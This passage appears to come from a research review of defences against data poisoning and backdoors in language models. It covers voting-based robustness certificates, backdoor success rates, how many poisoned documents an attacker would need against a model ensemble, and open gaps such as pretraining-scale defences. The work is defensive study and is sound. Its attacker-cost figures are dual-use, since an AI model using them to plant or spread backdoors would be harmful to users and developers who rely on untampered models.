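Voting also works for text, but changing one token changes the context for all later ones, so a certificate for a single vote doesn't cover a whole answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the certificates to phrases and to specific harmful outputs. Its method can certify some of an agent's tool calls when an attacker has modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In practical tests, voting cut backdoor success from 40–48% to below 6%. Training takes little extra compute, but every model must vote on every token.

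A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would need a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. In practice, far fewer models might be enough, though nobody seems to have tested this. If each model needs about 250 poisoned documents to pick up a backdoor, an attacker facing 50 models would have to place more than 6,000 to corrupt half of them.

### Where language-model evidence is missing

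No published study seems to compare multi-step adversarial training with rewriting on the same poisoned text at equal compute. Tests against adaptive attackers, who know the defence, are also scarce. *SCOUT* (2025), a defence that looks for words with an unusual influence on a classifier, leaves both adaptive attackers and text generation to future work.

The largest gap is in pretraining, where the data are least trustworthy and multiplying the compute is least practical. Souly and colleagues call for research on defences but don't test any at that scale. Rewriting the data might be practical there, because a rewriter with one billion weights would add about 5% to the compute for a model with 13 billion weights that sees its data once. It is an open question whether so small a rewriter would remove the poison, and whether it would damage the text that the larger model needs to learn from.
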